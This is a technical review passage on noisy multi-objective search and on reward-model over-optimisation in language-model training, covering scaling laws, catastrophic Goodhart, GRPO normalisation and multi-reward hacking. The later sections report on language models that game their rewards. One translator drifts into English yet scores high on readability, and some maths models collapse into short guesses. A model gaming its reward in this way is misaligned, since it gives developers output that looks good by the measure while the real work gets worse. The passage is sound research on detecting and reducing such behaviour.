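Daulton and colleagues compared NEHVI with other methods on four main problems:

- Branin-Currin, with 5 per cent noise.
- DTLZ2, a standard test problem, with 10 per cent noise.
- Tuning a video-streaming controller for high picture quality and little stalling, with noise from a random choice of network conditions.
- Designing a car frame, with 1 per cent noise.

NEHVI and a faster approximation of it did best on these problems. The posterior-mean version of EHVI was close behind, and ordinary EHVI was also close on some problems. In a separate study with noise of up to 30 per cent of each objective's range, NEHVI still did best.

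Ordinary EHVI often did better when it chose eight designs at a time than when it chose one. This is surprising, since choosing in batches leaves less information for each choice. Daulton and colleagues suggest that larger batches may help keep noise from leading to poor choices.

The benchmarks favoured methods that model noise. The added noise was normally distributed, as the surrogate assumes, and the surrogate was given its exact variance on every problem except video streaming. The researchers also scored each method by the true values of all the designs it had tested, so a method got full credit for a good design even if a user looking at the noisy scores would have overlooked it.

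### Postponing diversity

Jiang, Huang and Li (2026) argue in *Converge Then Diversify* that a search with very few tests should not pursue diversity from the start. Their method first gives the objectives equal weight and searches for a single point on the front. When the expected improvement from another test falls below 0.0001, it switches to hypervolume improvement and spreads out along the front. With noisy measurements, it uses the noisy versions of both criteria.

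They tested it on 20 problems with noise of about 10 per cent of each objective's range, allowing 100 tests per run and repeating each search 30 times. Here are some of the average hypervolumes, with quasi-random sampling (which spreads tests evenly and ignores the results) as a baseline. Higher is better, but values are comparable only within a row.

| Problem | Quasi-random sampling | NEHVI | Converge, then diversify |
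|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ2, two objectives | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.076 |
| DTLZ2, three objectives | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.092 |
| Car frame | 14.9 | 26.8 | 25.7 |
| Car side impact | 225 | 289 | 257 |

On DTLZ2 with three objectives, NEHVI did worse than sampling that did not use earlier results. This may differ from Daulton and colleagues' findings because of the budget and the size of the problem. Their DTLZ2 had 6 inputs, and their batch comparisons allowed 224 tests. The two-objective version in Jiang and colleagues had 11 inputs, and 24 of its 100 tests were used for the initial sample.

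In 140 comparisons with seven other methods under noise, the two-stage method was significantly better in 85, worse in 3 and not significantly different in 52. All three losses were to NEHVI, which it beat on 6 of the 20 problems, with no significant difference on the other 11. Without noise, it beat ordinary EHVI on 10 problems and lost on 2. So its advantage over hypervolume methods was smaller under noise, and probably comes from saving tests rather than from handling noise better.

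In *Do We Really Need to Approach the Entire Pareto Front*, Jiang, Huang and Li (2026) go further and search for only one balanced solution. They argue that a few hundred tests cannot cover a front with many objectives, and that the user will choose only one solution anyway. Their method looks for the solution closest to a "utopian point", which has an ideal value on every objective. Like NEHVI, it averages over plausible true scores for the designs already tested.

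On seven noisy problems, including a nine-objective car cab design, this method found significantly better single solutions than its competitors. Its solutions also had the highest combined hypervolume on most problems, although it did not aim for diversity. With so few tests, getting closer to the front can add more hypervolume than spreading out. However, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such a search reveals little about the range of trade-offs. Clustered solutions are a bigger drawback for a user who wants to see the alternatives before deciding.

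### When ignoring noise does little harm

According to Daulton and colleagues, Horn and colleagues had suggested that ignoring noise was the best approach, while Koch and colleagues had concluded that the question needed more research. Daulton and colleagues found a substantial benefit from modelling noise overall, but ordinary EHVI did best on a car side-impact problem with four objectives and 1 per cent noise when the methods tested one design at a time.

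Weak noise seldom reverses the order of two designs unless they are nearly equal, so advice to ignore noise may be sound at one noise level but poor at another.

Goh and Tan (2007), in *An Investigation on Noisy Environments in Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization*, found that low noise helped evolutionary search on some problems, while high noise reduced it to random search. Low noise may help because an occasional mistake preserves a solution that an exact comparison would have discarded, which could lead the search away from a local optimum. When mistakes are very common, selection no longer favours better solutions enough to guide the search.

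### Why storing noisy scores can preserve a front

Dinot, Doerr and colleagues prove in *Runtime Analyses of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms in the Presence of Noise* (2023) that a simple algorithm can find a complete front without any correction for noise. Their test problem, OneMinMax, uses strings of n bits, and the two objectives are to maximise the number of ones and the number of zeros. Every string is Pareto optimal, because each additional one replaces a zero. The front has n + 1 trade-offs, and the algorithm must find a string for each.

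The algorithm, SEMO (simple evolutionary multi-objective optimizer), starts with one random string. At each step, it copies a random string from its population, flips one random bit in the copy and scores the result. It keeps the new string unless an existing one dominates it, and discards any existing string whose scores the new one equals or dominates. With probability p, it scores a string as if one random bit were flipped, so the count of ones is off by one.

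If SEMO stores each string's first score, it covers the front in O(n² log n) steps on average as long as p is below a certain constant divided by n. The bound is the same without noise. If SEMO rescores every string at each step, Dinot and colleagues can prove this bound only for p below a constant divided by n². When p is well above (log n)/n² but still below 1/n, this version needs more than polynomial time.

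To see roughly why, suppose n is 1,000 and one score in 20,000 is wrong. With stored scores, SEMO can lose a correctly scored string only when it scores a new string wrongly, which has a probability of 0.00005 per step. It can rebuild a missing trade-off by picking a neighbouring string (probability about 1 in 1,000) and flipping a suitable bit (probability at least one half from the right neighbour). The probability of a repair is therefore about 0.0005 per step, about ten times that of a loss.

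If SEMO instead rescores about 1,000 strings at every step, it makes about 0.05 errors per step. Each error makes a string look the same as its neighbour, and SEMO discards one of the two. When k trade-offs are missing, SEMO recovers one with probability about k/1,000 per step. Losses and recoveries balance when k is about 50, so the search would almost never have all 1,001 trade-offs at once. In general, about pn² trade-offs are missing at the balance point, so this version starts to fail when p is not much more than 1/n².

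Rescoring also takes about 1,000 evaluations per step instead of one. Dinot and colleagues attribute the success of the version without rescoring mainly to the fact that SEMO keeps one string for each score, so when a string is lost, its neighbours are usually still there to replace it.

### What the toy problem leaves out

Lock-in, where an old lucky score keeps out better candidates, cannot happen on OneMinMax. A string's two scores add up to n even when the count is wrong, so no string can appear to dominate another. A string with a wrong score takes up one place in the population, and SEMO replaces it as soon as a new string gets the same score.

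Noise added directly to the scores can do more damage. It might give a string scores of 0.7n and 0.5n, which no real string can have. That string would appear to dominate every correctly scored string with 50 to 70 per cent ones, and an algorithm that stored scores might never remove it. Dinot and colleagues therefore doubt that their result extends to this kind of noise, and expect rescoring to work better.

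OneMinMax is also easy in other ways. It has no inferior solutions to reject, and SEMO can reach every trade-off by changing one bit at a time. The noise is also rare. In the example, 19,999 out of 20,000 scores are exact, whereas almost any accuracy score from 16 test items contains some error. Under the theorem, a run succeeds when the population contains the right strings, even if some of their recorded scores are wrong.

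### How much room NSGA-II needs

*Analysing the Robustness of NSGA-II under Noise* (Dang, Opris and colleagues, 2023) studies noise that does cause false dominance. With probability p, the noise raises all of a solution's scores by the same amount, which is larger than the range of true scores. A boosted solution then appears to dominate every solution without a boost. The algorithms draw new noise for their solutions in every generation.

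GSEMO, a version of SEMO that can flip several bits at once, performs very badly under this noise. It immediately discards any solution that appears dominated, so one boosted newcomer removes every existing solution without a boost. For any constant p between 0 and 1, the expected time to cover the front grows exponentially with the number of trade-offs. If p is 0.25, the bound of Dang and colleagues implies that GSEMO needs an average of at least about 20,000 generations to cover a front of 101 trade-offs and 400 million to cover one of 201.

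Rescoring is part of the reason. If GSEMO stored its scores, boosted solutions would soon take over the population. They would all have the same boost, so their order would be correct. The search would proceed as if there were no noise, except that only a share p of new solutions could enter. The same would not hold for normally distributed noise, because the errors vary in size.

NSGA-II, the algorithm behind most multi-objective prompt optimisers, can keep solutions that appear dominated. In each generation, it combines μ parents with μ offspring and keeps the best μ. Dang and colleagues analyse it on LeadingOnesTrailingZeroes, where the objectives are the number of ones at the start of a string and the number of zeros at the end. Most strings are not Pareto optimal on this problem, which makes it a harder test than OneMinMax.

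On average, 2pμ of the 2μ solutions have a boost, and these take the first places in the next generation. NSGA-II needs up to 4(n + 1) further places to be sure of preserving its progress among the others. The population must therefore satisfy

μ ≥ 4(n + 1)/(1 − 2(1 + c)p)

where c is a small positive margin for random variation in the number of boosts. If n is 100, the minimum is 404 without noise, just over 808 when p is 0.25, and just over 4,040 when p is 0.45. When the condition holds and crossover is not almost certain in every mating, NSGA-II covers the front in order n² generations on average.

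The population needed grows without limit as p approaches one half. When p is above one half, boosted solutions usually fill all μ places, so good solutions without a boost do not survive. Dang and colleagues prove that NSGA-II then almost certainly needs exponential time, although their proof covers only values of p between 1/2 and 10/19, populations proportional to n, and a version without crossover. In their experiments, NSGA-II was also more robust than GSEMO to normally distributed noise.

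Prompt searches keep far fewer solutions than this. Kumar and colleagues, for example, retain four prompts by default. The formula does not apply directly to them, because prompt searches have different noise and their users do not need a prompt for every trade-off. But a small population has the same weakness, because a few prompts that scored well by luck can fill it.

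## Over-optimisation of a reward model

More test items would reduce most of the noise in the earlier searches, but a search with only one reward model cannot average away that model's error. In several experiments, optimising against a reward model first improved the replies and then made them worse. It is still unclear how much of that decline random error can explain.

### Training and using a reward model

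A reward model learns from comparisons. An annotator reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then adjusts the model's scores r to minimise the average of

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which σ of the score difference is the probability that an annotator prefers the first reply. If a reward model scores both replies equally, that probability is 50 per cent and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the preferred reply one point higher, the probability is 73 per cent and the loss is 0.31. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

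There are two common ways to optimise against the scores. Best-of-n sampling generates n replies to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, the policy, so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The usual objective, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set it out, is the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a weight λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

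KL = Σ new(y) · log(new(y)/start(y))

where new(y) and start(y) are the probabilities of reply y under the new policy and the starting model. The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. A policy that returns only the top sixteenth of the starting model's replies makes each of them 16 times as likely, so its KL divergence is log 16, or 2.77.

Best-of-16 is less strict, because sometimes all 16 replies are mediocre. If a reply outscores a share u of the starting model's replies, best-of-n multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the replies that best-of-n returns gives, if there are no ties,

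KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original policy is about 1.84 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, so scores tend to rise in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

### Rise and fall of the gold reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports the founding experiment on this kind of over-optimisation. Human comparisons were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the OpenAI researchers replaced human judgement with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true objective. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, kept a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised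 a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

It rose and then fell. Writing d for √KL and R for the gain in gold reward, they fitted these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how well optimisation works at first, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes the gain. Each method has its own α and β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. This is good evidence that the formula is more than a convenient fit. The other formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting model.

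The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the height of the peak.) With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 replies per prompt, and the gain is 1.25. The gain falls back to zero at d = 5, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion replies per prompt. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

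Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. If α is unchanged, halving β makes the best-of-n peak twice as far away and twice as high. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, so larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold reward fell.

The effect of more data was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing. Training on the same 2,000 four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, but the researchers found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

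A larger policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation because it started out better. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. This comparison covers only two policy sizes.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement or the same damage. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. This result may depend heavily on the training settings.

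The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold reward on a single prompt can fall and then recover. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the reply with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The top reply out of 100 described a tornado. Its proxy score was nearly four times as high, but its gold reward was −0.34. The top reply out of 30,000 was a pothole, which had a higher gold reward than the sponge.

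### What independent noise can explain

The reply with the higher gold reward always won the comparison, so annotator mistakes did not cause this decline. The proxies' errors came from limited data and limited capacity to learn from it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considers a case in which those errors act like noise, with the proxy equal to the gold reward plus an independent error. The gold reward is normally distributed, and the error is either normal or confined to a very narrow range. The expected gold reward then follows the straight line of the shrinkage formula, exactly if the error is normal and approximately if its range is narrow. The expected gold reward rises by less than the proxy does, but further optimisation never lowers it.

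The measured gold reward did fall, so something in this account must be wrong. The error may have a heavier tail, it may depend on the gold reward, or another Goodhart mechanism may be causing the fall. The researchers think this mechanism is mainly extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves to replies unlike those in the training data. They link β mostly to extremal Goodhart, and link noise to the amount by which α falls below the proxy's own slope. This interpretation is based on the fitted curves, since the experiment did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

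On this reading, collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model as the policy changes should raise the final gold reward. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances d add up, splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds raises it by βd·log k. Retraining would reduce the damage described by β but not the shortfall in α. According to Wang and colleagues, later work on repeated retraining found that it slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains in each successive round. The log k term also implies diminishing gains.

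### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that it can't do this if the error has a heavy tail, meaning the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). By their theorem, if the proxy scores of the starting model's replies have a heavy upper tail, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

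The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high score t and raising the total probability of replies scoring above t to 10/t. This raises the average score by roughly 10 or more, because a probability of 10/t now goes to scores of at least t. The KL divergence is approximately (10/t) · log((10/t)/P(t)), where P(t) is the original probability of a score above t. How large this divergence is at high t depends on how fast P(t) shrinks as t grows.

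| Score t | New probability of exceeding t | KL if P(t) = 1/t³ | KL if P(t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the power law, the divergence needed for the same gain in average score keeps shrinking as t grows, while with the exponential tail it stays near 10.

If the true reward has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the starting model must have almost the same average true reward as that model. The proxy score can still grow without limit while the policy becomes no more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

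The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find them. With an ordinary KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, in which case the true reward could grow too. They think the danger is greater when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, because raising the score further then requires either more extreme exploits or fewer good replies. A bounded or light-tailed reward would rule out the catastrophe.

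They also prove a favourable result for independent, light-tailed errors. The best policy under a penalty of weight λ multiplies each reply's probability by a factor proportional to e^(M/λ), where the proxy score M is the true reward G plus the error. This factor equals e^(G/λ) · e^(error/λ). If the error is independent of G, the second term does not affect the distribution of G. Weakening the penalty therefore raises the true reward exactly as it would with a perfect proxy, and the error's only effect is to increase the KL divergence.

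Kwa and colleagues found no clear evidence of heavy tails in the scores of two real reward models, one based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-scoring sequences also found nothing extreme. Using the best sequence from this search 1 per cent of the time would raise Starling's average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13, which is far worse than selecting good replies.

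These tests measured the tail of the score rather than the tail of the error, though a light-tailed score is a strong sign of a light-tailed error. They covered only two models, and the search could not examine every sequence.

If the tails are light, independent error does not explain the falling gold reward. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error depends on the true reward, because replies that exploit the reward model also have features people dislike. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

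Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error depends on the true value, which is normally distributed. Options within one standard deviation of the average have noisy scores, while all others have exact ones. Nearly all the highest scores then go to ordinary options with lucky errors. As selection gets stronger, the expected true value of the top scorers approaches one standard deviation above average, because the better of the ordinary options are still more likely to score highly. Kwa and colleagues say incorrectly that it falls to the average, but they are right that it stops growing, even though the errors are unbiased and light-tailed.

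### Equal accuracy, unequal results

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the annotator's preferred reply higher. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts the outcome of optimisation. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs.

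Each pair's score was the gold reward gained by optimising the proxy, divided by the gain from optimising the gold model directly. The correlation between this score and the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for reinforcement learning. Accuracy is therefore informative, but proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. Because the 90 pairs share the same ten models, they amount to fewer than 90 independent tests.

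Under independent normal noise this variation should not occur. Suppose a share s of the proxy's variance comes from the true reward. By the shrinkage formula, s is also the share of the proxy gain that is real. Wen and colleagues calculate the link between s and accuracy numerically, but it has a simple form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π

At 75 per cent accuracy, half the proxy gain is real, and at 90 per cent about nine tenths is. Two equally accurate proxies should therefore do equally well, and neither should ever lower the gold reward.

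Some pairs in the experiment were far from this curve. When the gold model was trained on unaltered labels, best-of-n hardly lowered the gold reward with any proxy. When the gold model was trained on data with 15 per cent of the labels reversed, best-of-n lowered the gold reward noticeably with almost all proxies, including those of similar accuracy. Wen and colleagues conclude that noise dominates in the first case and that other Goodhart mechanisms contribute in the second.

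Wang and colleagues call an eventual fall in quality a "structural guarantee" when someone optimises a compressed objective. The first case doesn't support so strong a claim, but best-of-n stopped at 1,280 replies there, and quality might have fallen with more.

Accuracy is a weak guide partly because it is measured mostly on ordinary replies, while optimisation selects exceptional ones. Reinforcement learning optimised further than best-of-n, and its results correlated best with accuracy on pairs where the preferred reply ranked near the top. When Wen and colleagues kept accuracy as the measure but tested five replies per prompt instead of two, its correlation with the results of reinforcement learning rose only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67.

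### How much optimisation the data can support

The missing formula for data size came in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain in true reward grows in proportion to

√min(log C, KL)

where C is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Whichever of the two terms is smaller limits the gain.

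They derive this from a simplified model in which every possible reply has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A policy with a given KL divergence can't raise the average reward by more than σ√(2KL), however good its information. The amount of data imposes a second limit, because C comparisons involve at most 2C replies and nothing is known about any other reply. If a share p of all replies suits a given prompt, the policy chooses among about 2pC known candidates, and the best of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pC)) above average. The researchers also construct a set of comparisons that comes within a constant factor of the lower of these limits, even with noisy labels.

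The model suggests that the KL divergence can grow in line with log C, where C is the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify an extra divergence of about log 10, or 2.3. In best-of-n, that means sampling ten times as many replies per prompt.

To test the effect of C, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 replies. They fitted a straight line to this peak as a function of √(log C). With noiseless labels, the fit explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variance. On such a line, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons gives half the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000.

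The evidence for this exact formula is weaker than those percentages suggest. For the smallest proxy, log C without the square root fitted almost as well, at 99.0 per cent against 99.2. When noise changed about a third of the labels, the square-root formula explained 95 to 96 per cent, below the abstract's range, and log C fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. But the data rule out growth in proportion to C or √C, which fitted far worse. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square-root formula also fitted significantly better than log C.

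The experiment also differs from the theory behind it, in which the policy can gain only from replies that appeared in the comparisons. The experiment's test prompts were new and no comparison had included any of the replies, so the gains came from the reward model's ability to generalise. The fits test how the peak depends on C, not the joint formula with the KL divergence.

These results change two conclusions from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The effect of data size can now be described simply, at least for the height of the peak. The threshold of 2,000 comparisons also looks less general, since the new curve fits well from 600 comparisons upwards. The older finding that gains first rise with √KL still holds, and now has a mathematical explanation.

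The new theory does not explain why true reward falls. Its proxy is the expected true reward given all the comparisons, the same correction that Smith and Winkler proposed for the optimizer's curse. With that proxy, further optimisation eventually stops raising true reward but does not lower it. True reward can fall only if the reward model's scores differ from those expected values, as a trained network's scores can.

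Aouad and colleagues simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed pool of replies instead of training a policy. Both their experiment and the 2022 one used a gold model in place of people, so neither could detect replies that win comparisons but aren't what people want.

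## Optimising several noisy rewards at once

Many searches rank candidates by the sum of several proxies. If one proxy is much noisier than the others, its noise can largely determine the ranking.

Suppose a company ranks candidate replies by the sum of an accuracy score and a politeness score. Across the candidates, true accuracy and true politeness each have a variance of 1. The noise has a variance of 0.25 in the accuracy score and 4 in the politeness score, and all four parts are independent and normal. The sum has a variance of 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 4 = 6.25, and each part contributes to the selected replies' lead over the average candidate's score in proportion to its variance. So noise in the politeness score makes up 64 per cent of the lead, true accuracy and true politeness make up 16 per cent each, and noise in the accuracy score makes up 4 per cent.

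Shrinkage means multiplying each score by its reliability, the share of its variance that comes from real differences between replies. Reliability is 1/1.25 = 0.8 for accuracy and 1/5 = 0.2 for politeness. The table shows the true gains when the selected replies are one standard deviation above average on the combined score.

| How the company combines the scores | Gain in accuracy | Gain in politeness | Total |
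|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Divide each score by its standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Multiply each score by its reliability | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Politeness score only | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Weighting by reliability gives the highest total but halves the gain in politeness compared with the plain sum. Correcting for noise can therefore reduce the gain on whichever objective the company measures worst. Whatever the weights, the gains a in accuracy and p in politeness satisfy 1.25a² + 5p² = 1, so increasing one reduces the other. The highest total is the best choice only if the company values the two equally and doesn't mind an uneven split. Better measurement improves the whole trade-off. Averaging 16 politeness measurements would reduce the noise variance to 0.25, and the plain sum would then gain 0.63 on each objective.

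### Scale and noise in multi-reward training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method for language models, generates a group of replies to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much more or less likely training makes that reply. Developers with several rewards usually add them up before computing the advantage.

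Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that when rewards are added without first being normalised, those with the most variance dominate. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of their sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Their method normalises each reward within the group before adding, which makes both correlations 0.71. Rescaling a reward, for instance from 0–1 to 0–100, then has no effect.

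But the theorem applies whatever the reason for a high variance. Suppose both true objectives have a variance of 1 in their own units. Reward A measures its objective exactly, with a standard deviation of 1, and reward B has a standard deviation of 5. The table shows the true gains, as before.

| Why B varies more | Plain sum: gain in A, gain in B | Normalised: gain in A, gain in B |
|---|---|---|
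| Its scale is five times larger | 0.20, 0.98 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| It contains noise with a variance of 24 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.71, 0.14 |

Normalising solves the scale problem completely. In the noisy case, it stops B's noise from obscuring A but lowers the gain in B's objective. It can also amplify noise. If all replies are equally good on some objective and its reward varies only through tiny measurement errors, normalising gives those errors as much weight as real differences in another reward.

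A fixed error with a variance of 24 would give the same figures as noise in a single round of selection, but not over a long training run. Noise that changes with each scoring largely averages out over many updates, so it mainly slows learning, whereas a fixed error can push the model in the same wrong direction at each update.

Ichihara and colleagues tested the effect of noise on a bandit task, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Each of the 50 options had one true value, which three rewards measured with noise standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. One reward also had a tenth of the noisiest reward subtracted from it. MO-GRPO found good options faster than GRPO. This is unsurprising, since normalising the rewards raises the combined score's correlation with the true value from about 0.30 to 0.91 for randomly chosen options. But all three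 rewards measured the same objective, so giving the noisiest one less weight could not make the algorithm neglect an objective.

Their translation experiment involved misspecification. They trained three small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, the Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model eventually stopped writing Japanese, and one of its English outputs scored 0.99 for Japanese readability.

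A separate language model, acting as judge, preferred the GRPO-trained Llama's translations to the original model's only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the Llama trained with MO-GRPO. MO-GRPO also had the highest win rate with the other two models and in two tests on Chinese. Normalising the rewards reduced how much a model could gain by exploiting the readability measure, but it did not correct the measure itself.

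### Preserving differences between rewards

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalises each reward within the group before adding them together. It then normalises the totals across the whole training batch, so that including more rewards does not make the updates larger. Training occasionally failed without this last step.

Liu and colleagues' main concern is that GRPO loses information. Suppose a group of two replies is scored on two pass-or-fail tests, and one reply fails both. GRPO gives the better reply an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both, before the batch step. Contrary to Liu and colleagues' claim, GDPO with equal weights does not separate three replies when two pass only the first test and one passes only the second, because the normalised scores on the two tests are exact opposites and cancel.

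In five training runs on tool use, GDPO reached higher rewards than GRPO for both correctness and format. On mathematics problems with a length limit, it raised accuracy on AIME, a competition for school students, by up to 6.3 per cent for one model and 2.3 per cent for another. In one of these runs, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising. Programs could check correctness, format and length, so these results are weak evidence of how GDPO performs with noisy rewards. With noisy rewards, some of the extra distinctions that GDPO preserves would come from errors in the rewards.

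Liu and colleagues found that a model may optimise a much easier reward even when the harder one has a larger weight. They recommend giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold.

### When the easier reward takes over

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyse this failure with a simple model. A language model can guess briefly, which always earns a brevity reward, or try to solve the problem. In one example, a guess is correct 10 per cent of the time. An attempt is correct 91 per cent of the time, but both correct and short only 10 per cent. If correctness and brevity each earn a reward of 1, guessing earns 1.10 on average and solving earns 1.01.

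They prove that GRPO's average updates then lead to guessing from any starting policy. The result holds for any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one. Each reward measures what it should, but the total is misspecified because it scores a short wrong answer as highly as a long correct one. The result does not depend on noise.

Lowering the weight on brevity may not help. If all eight replies to a hard problem are wrong and only one is short, the short one gets an advantage of √7 (about 2.65) however small the weight, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the weight.

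Their defence, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), chooses one reward as an anchor and pays the others only when a reply earns the anchor. With correctness as the anchor, the training reward is

correct × (1 + λ × short)/(1 + λ)

where "correct" and "short" are each 0 or 1. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1.

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on maths problems with a reward for correctness and a second reward for either brevity or a negative final answer. Only about 5 per cent of the correct answers were negative. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts.

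| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B model | Brevity, 4B model | Negative answer, 1.7B model | Negative answer, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48 | 63 | 48 | 63 |
| Plain sum | 14 | 22 | 3 | 4 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20 | 21 | 4 | 62 |
| MO-GRPO | 15 | 22 | 3 | 2 |
| TAG | 45 | 58 | 49 | 63 |

With the plain sum and a brevity reward, both models' replies shrank to about nine tokens. TAG shortened replies by 33 and 44 per cent compared with correctness-only training, but solved 3 to 5 percentage points fewer problems. In programming tests with rewards for speed, TAG roughly matched correctness-only training, while the plain sum and MO-GRPO did much worse. MO-GRPO's failure shows that equalising variances does not remove the incentive to pursue an easy reward. However, the theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, which in some versions of the simple model keeps solving problems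 when GRPO switches to guessing.

Li and colleagues also prove that, for any positive λ, TAG leads models to solve problems rather than guess. But the proof assumes that trying to solve a problem produces short correct answers as often as guessing does, which was not true in their brevity test. The smaller model's bare guesses were right about 12 per cent of the time. After training on correctness alone, 31 per cent of its answers were correct, but only 4 per cent were both correct and short. With λ = 1, solving gives an average reward of 0.27/2 + 0.04, or about 0.18, compared with 0.12 for guessing. With λ = 3, solving would give only 0.11. Both models did learn to guess when they were rewarded only for short correct answers, and TAG approaches that rule as λ grows.

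To choose the anchor, TAG trains the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and picks the one that changes the model's behaviour least. In every test, that was correctness. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward that changes the model little need not match the true objective. A very noisy reward might also change it little, because its updates would mostly cancel out. The experiments checked correctness exactly, so they do not show whether TAG would avoid a noisy anchor.

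### Weak reward models

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, attribute reward hacking in image generation partly to weak reward models. Their four reward models predicted human preferences with 60 to 88 per cent accuracy. Training the image generator on the weakest model alone raised that model's score by 7.3 per cent over 400 steps, but lowered two scores for human preference by 2.8 and 4.4 per cent. Low accuracy could come from noise or misspecification, but this result points to misspecification, because independent noise would not make the other scores fall.

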